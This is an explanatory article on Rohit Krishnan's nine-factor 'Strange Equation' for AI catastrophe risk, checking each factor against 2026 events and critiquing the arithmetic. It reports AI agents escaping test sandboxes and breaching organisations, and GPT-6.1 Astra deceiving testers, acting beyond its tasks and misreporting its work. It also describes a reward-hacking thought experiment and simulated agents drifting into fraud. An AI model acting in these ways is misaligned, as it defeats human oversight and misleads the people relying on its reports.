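# Rohit Krishnan's "Strange Equation": estimating AI catastrophe as a chain of conditions

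## What is the Strange Equation, and why was it written?

The Strange Equation is a formula for estimating how likely it is that artificial intelligence will be catastrophic for humanity. It multiplies nine probabilities, one for each condition that would have to hold for the catastrophe to happen. Rohit Krishnan presented it in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon. He modelled it on the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

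Krishnan is an engineer and economist who has run a hedge fund and worked as a venture capitalist. He writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon and, according to his Freethink contributor profile, now works at the software company Bodo.ai.

The post's contents suggest that Krishnan wrote it in December 2022, though it is usually dated to 2023. He treated ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, as new, along with two systems that appeared within weeks of it, Google's robot-control model RT-1 and Meta's AI player of the negotiation game Diplomacy. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do) by 2027, and a stronger form with robotic abilities by 2038. The AI available then could write a sonata but, in his words, made "silly logical mistakes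 all the time".

### The worry behind it

Krishnan was responding to a fear that AI will become capable faster than people learn to handle it. Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers, had written at length on the risk, and he thought they had put the case best. He took two claims from them. The first is that people lose the ability to control a machine as its intelligence and abilities grow. The second is that the machine may not value what people value, in which case it could do enormous damage without intending any.

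Krishnan was not persuaded by the bare claim that AI could be dangerous, and he thought calls to make it safer didn't help when nobody knew how. He argued that nobody could have solved the problems of social media before it existed, and that online safety had to wait until the internet was cheap and widely used. He compared theorising about how a future AGI would behave to "creating an anthropology for a species that doesn't exist yet". Still, many clever people were frightened, and he wanted to check whether they had seen a real danger or were just absorbed in an interesting puzzle.

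Krishnan wrote the equation because he objected to the usual stories of AI catastrophe, in which an AI reduces the world to grey goo (a mass of self-copying nanomachines), sets off the nuclear arsenals or designs a pathogen. He said these stories assume "a level of sophistication that basically begs the answer". If a reader accepts that a machine is able and willing to do such things, and that nobody can stop it, catastrophe follows more or less by definition, yet those are the assumptions that needed an argument. Krishnan therefore separated them and asked how likely each one was.

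This complaint is fair when the argument is a story, but less fair to Carlsmith, whose report already splits the risk into stages and puts a probability on each. Krishnan cited the report, but wrote that he had looked for an AI counterpart to Drake's equation and "didn't find anything comparable".

### Drake's equation and Krishnan's

Drake had a practical reason for writing his equation. He was organising a meeting about the search for extraterrestrial life and realised, a few days ahead, that he needed an agenda. So he wrote down everything a person would have to know to predict how hard such life would be to detect. Looking at the list, he saw that multiplying the items together gave a number, N, of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. In its usual form the equation is:

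N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of planets around each such star that could support life. fl is the fraction of those planets that develop life, fi is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligent life, and fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that send out signals others could detect. L is the number of years a civilisation keeps sending them.

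Suppose, for illustration, that one star forms per year, half of stars have planets, each of those stars has two habitable planets, life always appears on them, a tenth of planets with life develop intelligence, a tenth of those send signals, and the signals last 10,000 years. N is then 100. If life instead appears on only one habitable planet in a thousand, N drops to 0.1, and probably no one in the galaxy is sending signals. Nobody knows which figure for life is closer to the truth, so the equation can't settle how many civilisations there are, but astronomers can use it to see which unknown matters most.

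Krishnan valued it for that. He described it as a Fermi estimate, a rough answer built up from several smaller guesses, and as a way to see what goes into a question that looks impossible to calculate. He also quoted a passage from "the new master", apparently ChatGPT, to the effect that Drake's equation is less a scientific equation than a means of organising thought. His own version reads:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

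The letters stand for the probabilities that the AI:

- has real intelligence (I)
- is agentic, with goals of its own that it acts on (A1)
- is able to act in the world (A2)
- is uncontrollable (U1)
- is unique, with no competitors of its own kind (U2)
- has an alien morality (A3)
- is self-improving (S)
- is deceptive (D)
- develops fast (F)

Drake's equation estimates a count across billions of stars, and several of its factors are frequencies that astronomers can in principle measure. Since 1961, they have found enough planets around other stars to estimate fp reasonably well. Krishnan's equation looks similar, but it estimates the chance of one event in one history. There is no population of planets that have built AGI from which to learn how often it turned out deceptive, so each factor has to be somebody's degree of belief.

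A reader who commented under the post described another difference: Drake's factors are static and don't depend on the people estimating them, whereas every factor in Krishnan's equation depends on what humans do about it. The reader argued that better AI makes the problem bigger on every factor, but also makes people better at solving problems, partly because they can use other AIs to help. The reader considered it an open question whether people's ability to solve the problem would keep up with its growth.

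The objection is sound, but the equation is still usable. A forecaster can read each letter as the probability of the condition given how people will probably respond, which is how people forecast wars and epidemics. But two forecasters who agree about the technology may then reach different numbers because they expect different responses from governments and companies. The number can also go out of date, or be wrong because people took it seriously and acted. Krishnan partly conceded the point when he wrote that most of the variables "can be treated as a function of time".

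### What Krishnan claimed for it

Krishnan offered the equation only as a way to structure a debate. He said he was willing to argue about every part of it and told readers to plug in their own numbers. He also supplied some of his own, joking that a sufficiently wonky essay is unfinished "until the author makes up some figures", and they gave a result well below most published estimates. He thought somebody should open a separate forecasting question on Metaculus for each variable, but hadn't found the time to do it himself. Despite this framing, the first dozen responses were all about the arithmetic, and he added a note to the post defending it.

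The exercise changed Krishnan's own view. By his account, he began "pretty heavily" in the camp that finds AI safety concerns silly, and just listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to the people who hold them. That is an odd result for a calculation that ended in a low number, and it suggests that listing the variables influenced him more than multiplying them. He still believed the subject was full of Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty too deep to put odds on. If so, his final figure is best treated as an illustration.

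Krishnan's practical advice does not depend on the figure either. He saw almost no chance of solving the problem "without direct iterative messing about with the tools as they're built". He argued that people working with nuclear materials or dangerous germs knew which outcome they were trying to prevent, but nobody really knows what form the danger from AI would take. He did not think anyone could make credible engineering statements about aligning a machine while also assuming it is autonomous, intelligent and capable. He thought hard constraints fixed in advance were unlikely to work on a system that has learned about everything in the world, and he expected users to keep tricking ChatGPT into giving answers its makers had tried to rule out.

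He proposed raising AI like a child instead. In his view, an AI first learns syntax, then facts (the stage he thought AI had reached), then how objects in the world relate to one another, and finally how to live among other people. It could learn that one doesn't blow up nuclear silos much as it learns that a ball won't balance on a piece of string.

Krishnan had more or less given up on lowering U1, the chance that the AI is uncontrollable, and hoped instead to lower A3, the chance that its morality is alien. He came close to saying this when he said that the best one can hope for is an AI that doesn't want to do terrible things, as opposed to one that can't. The comparison with physics is the weak part of his argument. If a robot gets gravity wrong, it drops the ball, and its makers can see the mistake and correct it, but a machine that understands a human norm and doesn't care about it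 may give no such sign. Learning by trial and error also takes time, as Krishnan recognised when he made fast development (F) the last of his conditions. If development is fast, there might be few trials to learn from.

Another commenter found the advice strange because humans are also autonomous, intelligent and capable, yet have managed not to destroy themselves. They have done so through an evolved conscience, social pressure and regulation, all of which Krishnan listed in the post. The commenter suggested that if people could formalise that process, they would have the engineering statements that Krishnan thought impossible. The post doesn't rule this out, but the only evidence for the method is that it has worked for humans, and Krishnan had already called that evidence weak because it comes from a sample of one.

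### Evans's equation and the betting

After publishing, Krishnan discovered that the writer Jon Evans had made a similar equation a couple of months earlier, and added a note about it. Evans, in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7*, a 2022 piece subtitled "The Inferno of the Nerds", asked whether people tinkering with AI might inadvertently create a "dread superintelligent godlike entity", or whether other AI risks deserve more of the worry. His equation uses different parameters, but Krishnan found it close enough to his own to feel confident that the two of them were "not totally wrong". He recommended reading both because they also differed enough. The resemblance is weak evidence for either formula, because two writers listing the requirements for the same feared catastrophe in the same year are likely to produce similar lists, whether or not the catastrophe has those requirements.

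A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, then opened a market on whether either equation would catch on, titled *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent*. The options were the "Krishnan Equation" (the market creator's name for it), the Evans Equation, some other equation, and none. Traders put 70% on no equation becoming established, 15% on another one, 8% on Krishnan's and 6% on Evans's. Only a dozen people traded, and the creator warned that the outcome might depend on a subjective judgement of popularity, so the odds show little more than the doubts of a few interested people.

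One user on the page called both posts "terrible", arguing that Krishnan and Evans had split the problem into a string of conditions that clearly aren't all necessary for a catastrophe, and had also set the individual probabilities too low. The user preferred Carlsmith's breakdown and wondered whether his report might count as the "other equation".

### What Krishnan has said since

Krishnan has remained sceptical about catastrophe, though not about the technology. In *The AI vibe shift*, an article he wrote for Freethink after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called the model amazing and described AGI as "still in the offing". He described the idea of AI as an existential threat (one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) as "fanciful and not backed by evidence".

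His reasons were that people adjust to technology at human speed and that AI can't simply be dropped into a problem to fix it. He also argued that growth always runs into real constraints, such as energy, materials or coordination, even if nobody can tell in advance which one will limit it. As evidence, he pointed out that Chinese companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek had released models trained with more compute than the level people had once thought dangerous, many with little safety training by the standards of 2023, and that no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" had followed. That evidence stops in 2025, and AI systems have since become far better at hacking.

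The article restates the 2022 advice as a general rule: "We make tech safe as we build it." Krishnan argued that builders have no choice, because people refuse to use unsafe products. Nobody would drive even a very fast car if it turned right when they steered left. This argument works well for faults that users notice, but it is much weaker against an AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to, a possibility Krishnan himself had labeled D.

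Krishnan cited a historical parallel from the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that by 1980 the world would be dangerously small for the explosives it could make. Seventy years later, the world is several times richer, and deaths from armed conflict between and within states have declined. Krishnan concluded that advanced technology "doesn't inevitably translate into catastrophe". That is true, but it is also consistent with a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe. He granted that nobody can prove the future will be safe, and he gave no new probability.

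By 2026 Krishnan had a name for his long-standing objection to the worry about AGI and superintelligence. In an interview, Public Service Podcast's *Rohit Krishnan*, he called it "a Hayekian critique". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could ever collect the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is never written down. Krishnan thinks that, likewise, no amount of training will teach one model everything and free it from having to coordinate with others. He said that even the AI companies, where data is plentiful and automation has gone furthest, still keep people involved because of their local knowledge. He therefore expects "a pantheon of the future as opposed to a unitary God". An AI powerful enough to escape Hayek's argument would be so powerful that "you can imagine anything else at that point", he said,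 which repeats his 2022 complaint about begging the question.

Hayek's argument is a reason to doubt that a machine could know everything, but less clearly a reason to doubt that one could be dangerous. A system could do great harm while knowing only somewhat more than the people trying to stop it.

Krishnan's own experiments have meanwhile revealed a different kind of problem. He has been putting AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, into simulated companies, including one built on the published emails of the bankrupt energy firm Enron. He told Public Service Podcast that a company can go wrong even when each agent does its own job properly. One agent handles finance, another engineering and another customers. When a customer has a serious problem, the agents misread the situation and soften the bad news as they pass it along. When better information arrives, no agent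 corrects the shared account because none treats that as its job. The result can amount to fraud that no agent intended. Krishnan treats this mainly as a limit on how useful agents can be without human supervision, and as a reason to design better institutions for them.

Krishnan appears never to have revised his figures for the nine conditions. His talk of a pantheon would lower U2, the chance that the AI is unique, even further. The simulated companies are evidence in the other direction, because a group of agents did harm there although none of them was unique, had alien morals or was trying to deceive anyone. Fraud in a simulated company is far less serious than the end of humanity, but the Strange Equation has no variable for this kind of failure.

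## What are the nine conditions, and how do they look in late 2026?

Krishnan expected most of his nine conditions to change with time, and many have. By late 2026, real intelligence looks largely met, as does agency, though in a weaker sense than his. Five more look partly met: the ability to act in the world, uncontrollability, self-improvement, deception and fast development. The evidence on uniqueness and alien morality is thinner and mostly favours Krishnan. This sorting is rough because he defined several conditions so loosely that two people studying the same AI system could disagree about whether it meets them.

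### Real intelligence (I)

Krishnan thought real intelligence was hard to define but easy to recognise, and he settled for asking whether a system behaves as if it were intelligent. He didn't argue separately that catastrophe requires real intelligence, presumably because the stories he was answering all begin with a machine that can outthink people.

His case that machines could get there started from computing power. In Strange Loop Canon, he quoted a figure for the brain's capacity of around 10^23 FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic). Another estimate, 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 operations per second, is based on how fast the brain passes signals around its network, converted into arithmetic using the ratio between the two in a few computers. If both figures are rates, they differ by a factor of at least about 300,000, which is too much to show how close computers were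 to matching a brain. Krishnan said to take the numbers with "a pile of salt" and concluded only that if one kind of matter can compute thoughts, another kind probably can too. He added that brains also carry the results of a very long evolution, and that nobody knew how much training data it would take to replace that.

One reader replied in the comments that machine learning was not on a path to AGI, and so would never become capable enough to be a problem. That objection looks much weaker in late 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes what GPT-6 Astra could do when OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI showed it formatting legal documents, navigating a Texas government website and building a 3D model of a car's transmission. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it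 had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

These demonstrations show that the model has broad abilities, but OpenAI and its staff picked them, so they don't show how often it fails. Krishnan had thought that general ability would require linking many separate models, but a single model did all of this. Someone could still deny that this is "real" intelligence, and his definition doesn't settle the question, but by the behavioural standard he proposed, the condition looks largely met.

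### Agency (A1)

For Krishnan, an agentic AI has goals of its own. ChatGPT was "entirely reactive", he wrote, and didn't seem to have an inner self with motives. People got their motives from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, in which each generation had to aim at least at survival, and AI has no such history. Some people argue that a system will develop motives from whatever goal its makers give it, which Krishnan found "kind of conjectural". He would have been more impressed by a machine that invented the necessary nanotechnology on its own when asked how to build a warp drive. But he found it hard to imagine an extremely intelligent machine without agency, and said he might argue that one was impossible.

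"Entirely reactive" is no longer a fair description. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. In OpenAI's internal tests, it also acted outside the tasks it had been given, which a program that only reacts would not do.

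Still, a person set each of those tasks, and there is no sign in the reports that the model had a purpose that carried over from one task to the next. Today's agents have agency in the sense that they choose their own steps towards a goal, but there is little evidence that they choose the goal itself. Krishnan seems to mean agency in the second sense. Much of the worry about AI, however, also applies to agents that choose only their steps, because a person can give them a bad goal or describe a good one poorly.

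### Able to act in the world (A2)

One of Krishnan's conditions is that the AI can act successfully in the world, since even an intelligent AI with its own plans does no harm if those plans fail. To succeed, it needs an accurate picture of the world, which Krishnan thought the AI of 2022 lacked. It made mistakes about history, geography, physics and causality that seemed to come from a parallel universe, because it knew the world only through text and images, which leave a great deal out.

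His "personal bet" for fixing this was on robots. A robot has to work out some physics to catch a ball, even if it could never write down the equations. He cited self-driving cars and Google's RT-1 as early signs, and credited RT-1 with a 97% success rate on new tasks.

Its successors are now being tested in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest robot-control model in November. In a proof-of-concept trial, humanoid robots using the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and put them in the right containers, with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). That is a point lower than RT-1's rate, but the two aren't comparable because the tasks were different, and a high success rate is hard to achieve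 on a working production line. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, pointed out that DeepMind had not disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model attempted ten household and light industrial tasks, ten times each, in rooms it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and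 none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots are slower still. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index, includes a set of especially hard tasks on physical machines. The best language model completes about one in ten of them, and each success takes around half an hour and costs $115 in computing. Robots with that performance would be impractical for housework or for taking control by force.

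Krishnan was also partly wrong to expect that AI would learn about the world through robots. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robot control. Playground suspects that AI companies have been training these models on robot tasks, so the results may not come from training on text alone. Either way, it is no longer accurate to say that such models simply get physics wrong.

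The condition is closer to being met on computers, where an AI can act without hands. The clearest evidence is a series of break-ins that nobody ordered.

### Uncontrollable (U1)

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Both companies' agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them during testing. By late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though these were not necessarily escapes (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

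Anthropic attributed its incidents to failures of the testing environment. Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) thought the larger lesson was that organisations need better controls on what agents can reach. Both explanations blame the containment. This is somewhat reassuring because people know how to fix containment, but a system that stays within its limits only while the containment holds is under weaker control than one that stays because its makers told it to.

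Krishnan meant something broader. Early programs predictably followed their programmers' step-by-step instructions. Later software, at Facebook's scale, grew so complicated that engineers had to study its behaviour from outside, as one studies an animal. It is harder still to work out why a neural network does what it does, or to remove something it has learned. He cited users who tricked ChatGPT into breaking its rules, and an experiment in which the research group Redwood Research tried to train a model to write stories without violence, but violence kept getting through. He concluded that a sufficiently capable AI can't be controllable, but a few lines later he asked whether that was true and answered "It's unclear".

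Krishnan blurred several problems by using one word for them. A system may be hard to predict, hard to explain, easy for users to misuse, or impossible for its makers to stop. Current AI has the first three faults to some degree. Catastrophe requires the fourth, and the record there is better. The broadcaster CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in testing and the company's researchers raised concerns. The model could not prevent this. Krishnan also noted that terrorists and mad scientists are uncontrollable too, and that limits on what they want and what they can do have kept the damage down.

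### Unique (U2)

Events of the last four years have favored Krishnan's view on this condition. Humanity is unique, with no competitors of its own kind, but individual humans are not, and he thought this had been "our salvation" because people who want to do harm meet resistance from other people. He expected competing AIs to check one another in the same way. Some writers reply that advanced AIs would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, which he dismissed as "speculative fantasy", at least for the time being.

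No laboratory is clearly ahead of the rest. In Playground's average of model rankings across 13 coding benchmarks, GPT-6.2 Astra is at the 86th percentile and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at the 84th. GPT-6.2 Astra is well ahead in robot control, but leads there don't last. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems in Playground's robot index came out within the previous three months.

This is good evidence against a single dominant AI, but weaker evidence for the safety that Krishnan hoped would follow. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but that is no particular reason to expect their models to keep each other in check. The summer's break-ins suggest that rivals can share a weakness, since agents from both companies escaped within weeks. Krishnan's own examples are also awkward for his argument. He observed that viruses and asteroids aren't unique either, but viruses have still killed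 a great many people.

He also left open what counts as a competitor. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and it isn't obvious whether those copies are competitors or a single AI. Someone who counts them as a single AI could think U2 much more likely than it first appears from the market.

### Alien morality (A3)

By Krishnan's generous standard, an AI has a human-like morality if it does things that are conceivably in people's interest, in a way they could look at and think "yup, fair". He declined to be more exact because pinning down human morality would be "an insane trip into spaghetti code". He thought that if an AI met this standard, people would be fine even if they couldn't control it.

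His evidence against today's models came from the writer Scott Alexander, who had collected mistakes no human would make. For example, ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to hotwire a car, but would explain it if the user wrote the request in a simple computer encoding. It seemed to have learned which requests to refuse without learning what was wrong with them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted that AI will kill everyone, argues more generally that human values are fragile, and that leaving out even a small part of them could produce a world people would find horribly strange. Krishnan accepted this but didn't think it settled much. Human values grew out of a shared history and fit together for a reason, so he found it hard to picture an AI that still lacked the basic ideas of human life after people had trained it on human material to act in the human world. He compared it to imagining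 a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. He also pointed out that morality evolved and that even animals have empathy, though he admitted that none of this amounts to certainty.

AI has improved a lot on the kind of failure that Alexander collected. 凤凰网 reported that Google DeepMind had built a test from several hundred harmful requests to robots, disguised as ordinary ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. Krishnan would have expected this improvement from models trained on human norms. But one request in 200 still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying.

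The test measures refusals, and a model could refuse every time because it shares the norm or because training rewarded refusing. This makes A3 the hardest of the nine conditions to check. Yudkowsky worries about what an AI would do with far more power than anyone has given one, and good behaviour in a test is only modest evidence about that.

### Self-improving (S)

Krishnan wrote that few people lose sleep over supervillains because there is a limit to how much one person can do, and even a villain who studies hard soon gets less and less out of it. But an AI with enough resources could keep improving on almost every dimension. He thought that an AI with all the earlier properties would "probably" still be manageable without this ability, and that with it the bad properties would grow. His evidence in 2022, which he called a "stepping stone", was that people had begun to use AI tools to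 train other AI, and that AI was getting better at coding and science.

Developers have since moved some way beyond it. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon to help develop its robots, Gasgoo reported. The model turns real scenes into simulated training data and analyses failed attempts to speed up the next version. Artificial Analysis allowed a smaller kind of improvement in its humanoid test. Each model had five practice runs at a task, when it could write notes and code for itself, and it began every scored run with a copy of those files.

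AI now does part of the work of making better AI, but people still run the process, and neither case is the runaway improvement that people fear. Google's engineers decide what to train and when, and in the humanoid test the models' notes got longer but the underlying models didn't change. Krishnan set no threshold for "self-improving", which could cover anything from keeping a notebook to designing a successor without human help.

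His assumption that improvement makes bad properties worse is also questionable. Gemini 4 Argon is harder to misuse than the model before it. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a big advance on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI judged it unfit to release.

### Deceptive (D)

Krishnan included deception because he reasoned that people would switch off a machine if they could see that it meant harm. He thought any sufficiently complex system would look for the easiest route to its goal, which is sometimes to lie. His example was Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, which had learned to bluff. People disagreed about how much of this was real lying and how much was programming, but he didn't think it mattered, since the other players were deceived either way.

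He also described a thought experiment by the researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, in which an AI guards a diamond that its trainers can see only through cameras. The trainers want the diamond to be safe, but they can only reward the AI when the diamond looks safe on camera, so it could learn to keep the images looking right without protecting the diamond. Krishnan found some comfort in early work on detecting lies from a model's internal activity, and noted that people mostly trust each other even though they are very good at lying.

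GPT-6.1 Astra has made the problem less hypothetical. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond a request without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) says more mildly that the model could fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. That may mean anything from a careless summary to a deliberate cover-up. Human employees also misreport their work, so this is poor evidence that the model has an alien morality.

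The condition requires successful deception, and this attempt failed because OpenAI caught it. Every other known case was also caught, since a model that fooled its testers completely would pass and nobody would record the deception. The evidence now shows that models sometimes deceive, but it can't rule out that some have succeeded.

### Fast development (F)

Krishnan's last condition, which he called perhaps "the weirdest of them all", concerns a loop in which the AI keeps using its gains in intelligence to make itself smarter, and wipes everyone out before they have worked out "the first few terms" of the equation. Given enough time, people could test and correct even an AI that met the other eight conditions. He accepted that AI progress was accelerating, but doubted that the acceleration could continue unless AI came to need much less energy.

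It has continued in one area, robot control. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system at a given time will outscore π0, the leading system of October 2024, on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks and are now around 100 to 1. If that pace held for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, compared with about a quarter at the older pace.

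The recent trend rests on very few data points. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within eight days of each other in November and together multiplied the odds by about five, while models built specifically for robots have kept to the slower trend. If Playground is right that the companies trained their models for robots, people caused the jump by deciding to work on something they had neglected. Krishnan defined F as an AI improving itself in a loop, so this progress, though fast, would not count.

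The time people have to test and correct an AI is easier to observe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November.

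## How does the equation reach a low number, and is the multiplication sound?

Krishnan gets a low number because he multiplies nine probabilities, and the product of nine numbers below 1 is small unless nearly all of them are close to 1. The multiplication is sound if each figure is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. If each figure is instead the probability of a condition considered alone, the product could easily be ten times too low, and possibly a hundred times.

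Krishnan published his figures as an image, which is missing from stored copies of the post, and nobody seems to have quoted them elsewhere. In the text of the Strange Loop Canon post, he wrote only that the result is "much lower than most other estimates", such as those from Metaculus and Carlsmith's report.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that all nine conditions are equally likely and independent of one another. The chance that all of them hold is then:

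| Probability of each condition | Probability of all nine |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |

Nine conditions with a probability of about 72% each give a total of 5%, so someone can think every condition is more likely than not and still estimate a small chance of catastrophe. The total is also very sensitive to the guesses. Lowering all nine from 90% to 80% cuts it by about two-thirds.

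Eight conditions at 90% and one at 10% multiply to about 4%, the same as nine at 70%, but the first estimate depends less on the conditions being independent. The chance that all nine hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so if that is really 10%, the total is at most 10%, however the conditions are related. With nine conditions at 70%, the total could be as high as 70% if they always occurred together. Krishnan sounded most doubtful about uniqueness and alien morality. If he gave either of them a very low figure, his result is more robust than most of its critics assume.

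Krishnan also set no end date, although he expected most of the variables to change with time. The chance that somebody builds a self-improving AI by 2030 is very different from the chance that somebody ever does. He asked whether people will eventually see an AI that is smarter than they are, can improve itself and does so fast, possibly with a morality different enough to threaten them, and he answered "Probably". That makes I, S and F together more likely than not in the long run. If their joint probability is 50%, the other six conditions need only about 68% each to bring the total to 5%. A low number is easier to defend for the next decade than for all time, and comparing Krishnan's estimate with Carlsmith's, which runs to 2070, is of little use unless both have the same deadline.

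### Krishnan's defence

In the note he added for his first critics, Krishnan said he assumed the variables were independent because one can occur without another. An AI could be intelligent and have an alien morality, improve itself slowly, or deceive people while remaining controllable.

These examples show that the conditions are distinct, but not that they are independent. Two events are independent only if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A person can be tall without being heavy, but learning that a stranger is two metres tall should still raise your estimate of their weight. Similarly, an AI that can deceive its makers might still be controllable, but it would surely be harder to control than one that can't.

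Several of the conditions also have a common cause. A more capable AI would probably be better at acting in the world, deceiving people and improving itself. Other conditions may make each other less likely. Krishnan thought that an AI trained by people to act in the human world would pick up human ideas, in which case meeting A2 makes A3 less likely. Links like this would make the true probability lower than the simple product, but there seem to be more links that raise it.

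Krishnan had a better argument. He wasn't very worried about dependence because a forecaster who keeps the other factors in mind would "naturally dial up or down" each figure. For example, someone picturing an AI with human-level intelligence might raise the chance that it is uncontrollable. A figure adjusted like this is a conditional probability, and the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, known as the chain rule, is a theorem:

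P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

For a third condition C, the forecaster multiplies by P(C|A and B), and so on through the ninth condition. The rule holds whether or not the conditions are independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI is deceptive, a 50% chance that it is uncontrollable, and a 75% chance that it is uncontrollable if it is deceptive. The chance of both is then 40% × 75%, or 30%. Assuming independence would instead give 40% × 50%, or 20%.

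Krishnan's two arguments therefore describe different calculations. He needed to assume independence only if he didn't adjust his figures for the earlier conditions. The wording of the post suggests that he did adjust them. He introduced deception with "If all of the above were true" and said much the same about fast development, so a reader who takes the conditions in order is already picturing an AI that meets the earlier ones. He also suggested opening a separate Metaculus question for each variable, but forecasters would then lose this context unless each question included an instruction to assume that the earlier conditions held.

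He made one exception: "At the extremes all correlations go to 1". He called this a major lesson from finance, where investments that usually move separately can all fall together in a crash. *Math BayesTheorem*, a page of notes drawing on the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, shows how much correlation can matter with an example of five securities, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all five default is 0.00003%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 5%, about 160,000 times as high.

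Krishnan took this as a reason to limit the equation to "smart enough AI" and leave out a hypothetical machine intelligent enough to invent warp drives and time travel. But a bank that left crashes out of its risk estimate would omit the events most likely to ruin it. Many people who worry about AI are thinking of something much closer to the machine he excluded than to the one he kept.

His complaint about begging the question is a good reason to ask how likely such a machine is, but it doesn't make the probability zero. If there were a 5% chance of one, and half of those cases ended in catastrophe, they would add 2.5 percentage points to the total, more than ten times the result of multiplying nine even chances together.

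### How much correlation can matter

In a simple example, there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is powerful and hard to manage, and each of the nine conditions has a 90% chance of holding. In the other, AI is limited and manageable, and each condition has a 10% chance. Within each world, the conditions are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should give each condition a 50% probability, and multiplying the nine probabilities gives 0.2%.

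The true answer is 19.4%, about a hundred times higher. The probability that all nine conditions hold is 0.9^9, or 38.7%, in the dangerous world and 0.1^9, or practically zero, in the safe world, and 19.4% is the average of the two.

The chain rule gives the same result and shows how much the forecaster needs to raise the later probabilities. The first condition has a probability of 50%. If it holds, this is probably the dangerous world, so the probability of the second rises to 82%. If both hold, the probability of the third rises to 89%, and each later condition has a probability of about 90% if all the earlier ones hold. A forecaster who knew that the conditions were related and cautiously raised the last eight from 50% to 60% would get only a 0.8% chance that all nine conditions hold.

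The example is deliberately extreme. If the probabilities are 70% in one world and 30% in the other, the answer is 2%, still ten times the simple product. Nobody knows which version better describes AI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The Manifold user who called Krishnan's and Evans's posts terrible referred readers to the "multi-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's idea, which is usually called the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a forecast by Silver, who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight.

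In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, he reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

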